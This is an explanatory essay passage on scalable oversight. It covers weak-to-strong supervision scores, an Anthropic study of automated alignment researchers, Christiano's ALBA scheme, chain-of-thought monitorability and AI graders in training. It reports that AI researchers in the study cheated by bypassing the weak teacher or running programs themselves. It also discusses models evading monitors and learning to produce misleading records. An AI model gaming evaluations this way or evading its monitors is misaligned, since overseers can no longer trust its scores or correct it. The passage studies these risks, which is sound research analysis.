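PGR stands for "performance gap recovered", and the best possible score is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best possible score is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher's score and the best possible score, so the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75.

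Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI find better methods for this. Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a pair of small open models. Nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

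The method worked well on new mathematics tasks (0.94) and less well on programming tasks (0.47). When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suggested that the trial was too simple, and noted that the AI researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

If such methods became reliable, ALBA could relax the requirement that every overseer be more capable than its learner. The student in these experiments already has the relevant abilities, and the teacher only has to bring them out. ALBA's learner may also acquire skills from unscored episodes, but its training rewards it for getting high scores from its overseer. A student that recovers the right answers despite a teacher's random mistakes might still exploit mistakes it can predict. The experiments also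 measure success against known correct answers, which ALBA's designers wouldn't have for the questions they care about.

Combining several weak teachers comes closer to amplification. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), several weak models jointly choose each token of the labels, and the strong student learns more from these labels than from weaker supervision. The group teaches better than its members do, as ALBA's overseer is supposed to, but it only pools their judgements and doesn't divide the work.

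The AI researchers also cheated in the Anthropic study. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the student judge programs, but it ran the programs itself and read off the results. People detected and disqualified these entries. The incidents are mild, but they resemble Christiano's plagiarism problem, because people couldn't tell from a high score alone how the system had obtained it.

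### Reading the learner's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives an overseer a more readable version of the record C, but this advantage may be shrinking. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra as finding a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. However, OpenAI based its concern about evasion largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. OpenAI tries to hide this reasoning from the graders that influence rewards, since a model might otherwise learn to write whatever earns high scores. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders did see it in some of the training of recent models. ALBA passes C to the same overseer whose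 scores train the learner, so it could teach the learner to produce misleading records as well as misleading actions.

### How close laboratories' plans come to ALBA

Companies already use AI systems to score other AI systems in training. Redwood Research describes graders that are language models. They read a transcript of what a model did and produce a score that affects the reward. This is the part of current practice most like ALBA, because both replace most human judgements with a trained model's and rely on that model being hard to fool.

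ALBA keeps each learner less capable than its overseer, while companies generally try to make each new model as capable as they can, so a new model may well be more capable than its predecessor. Companies also use rewards that depend on results, such as whether a program passes its tests, whereas ALBA would have an overseer judge each action beforehand. Even Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on today's systems. They thought that closer monitoring was enough for now and that the loss in performance would be justified only for much more capable systems.

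Anthropic hopes that automated researchers will find weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects. It could then use those methods to train the same AI systems to judge research that has no simple measure of success, and the improved systems could find better methods. As in ALBA, each generation would help to train a more capable successor. But it would mainly contribute new training methods, whereas an ALBA agent scores its successor's individual actions. People would also be involved at every stage. Anthropic said that automated research requires human inspection of both the results and the methods, as well as evaluations the AI can't tamper with.

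That inspection becomes harder as the research improves. Anthropic warned of an "alien science" whose ideas people can't easily verify, and said that checking results might replace finding ideas as the main bottleneck. A person who must approve a training method they don't understand is in much the same position as ALBA's overseer when it receives a record it can't interpret.

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects more generally to companies' plans to have slightly superhuman AI align a superintelligent successor. It argues that companies relying on AI to solve alignment are admitting that they don't expect to solve it themselves, and that they can't know how hard the remaining work is. The objection is weaker against ALBA, because Christiano specified in advance what each agent would do and which problems people had to solve before using ALBA. A company that lets AI choose the method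 has no such list, and would need another way to tell whether the chosen method is safe.
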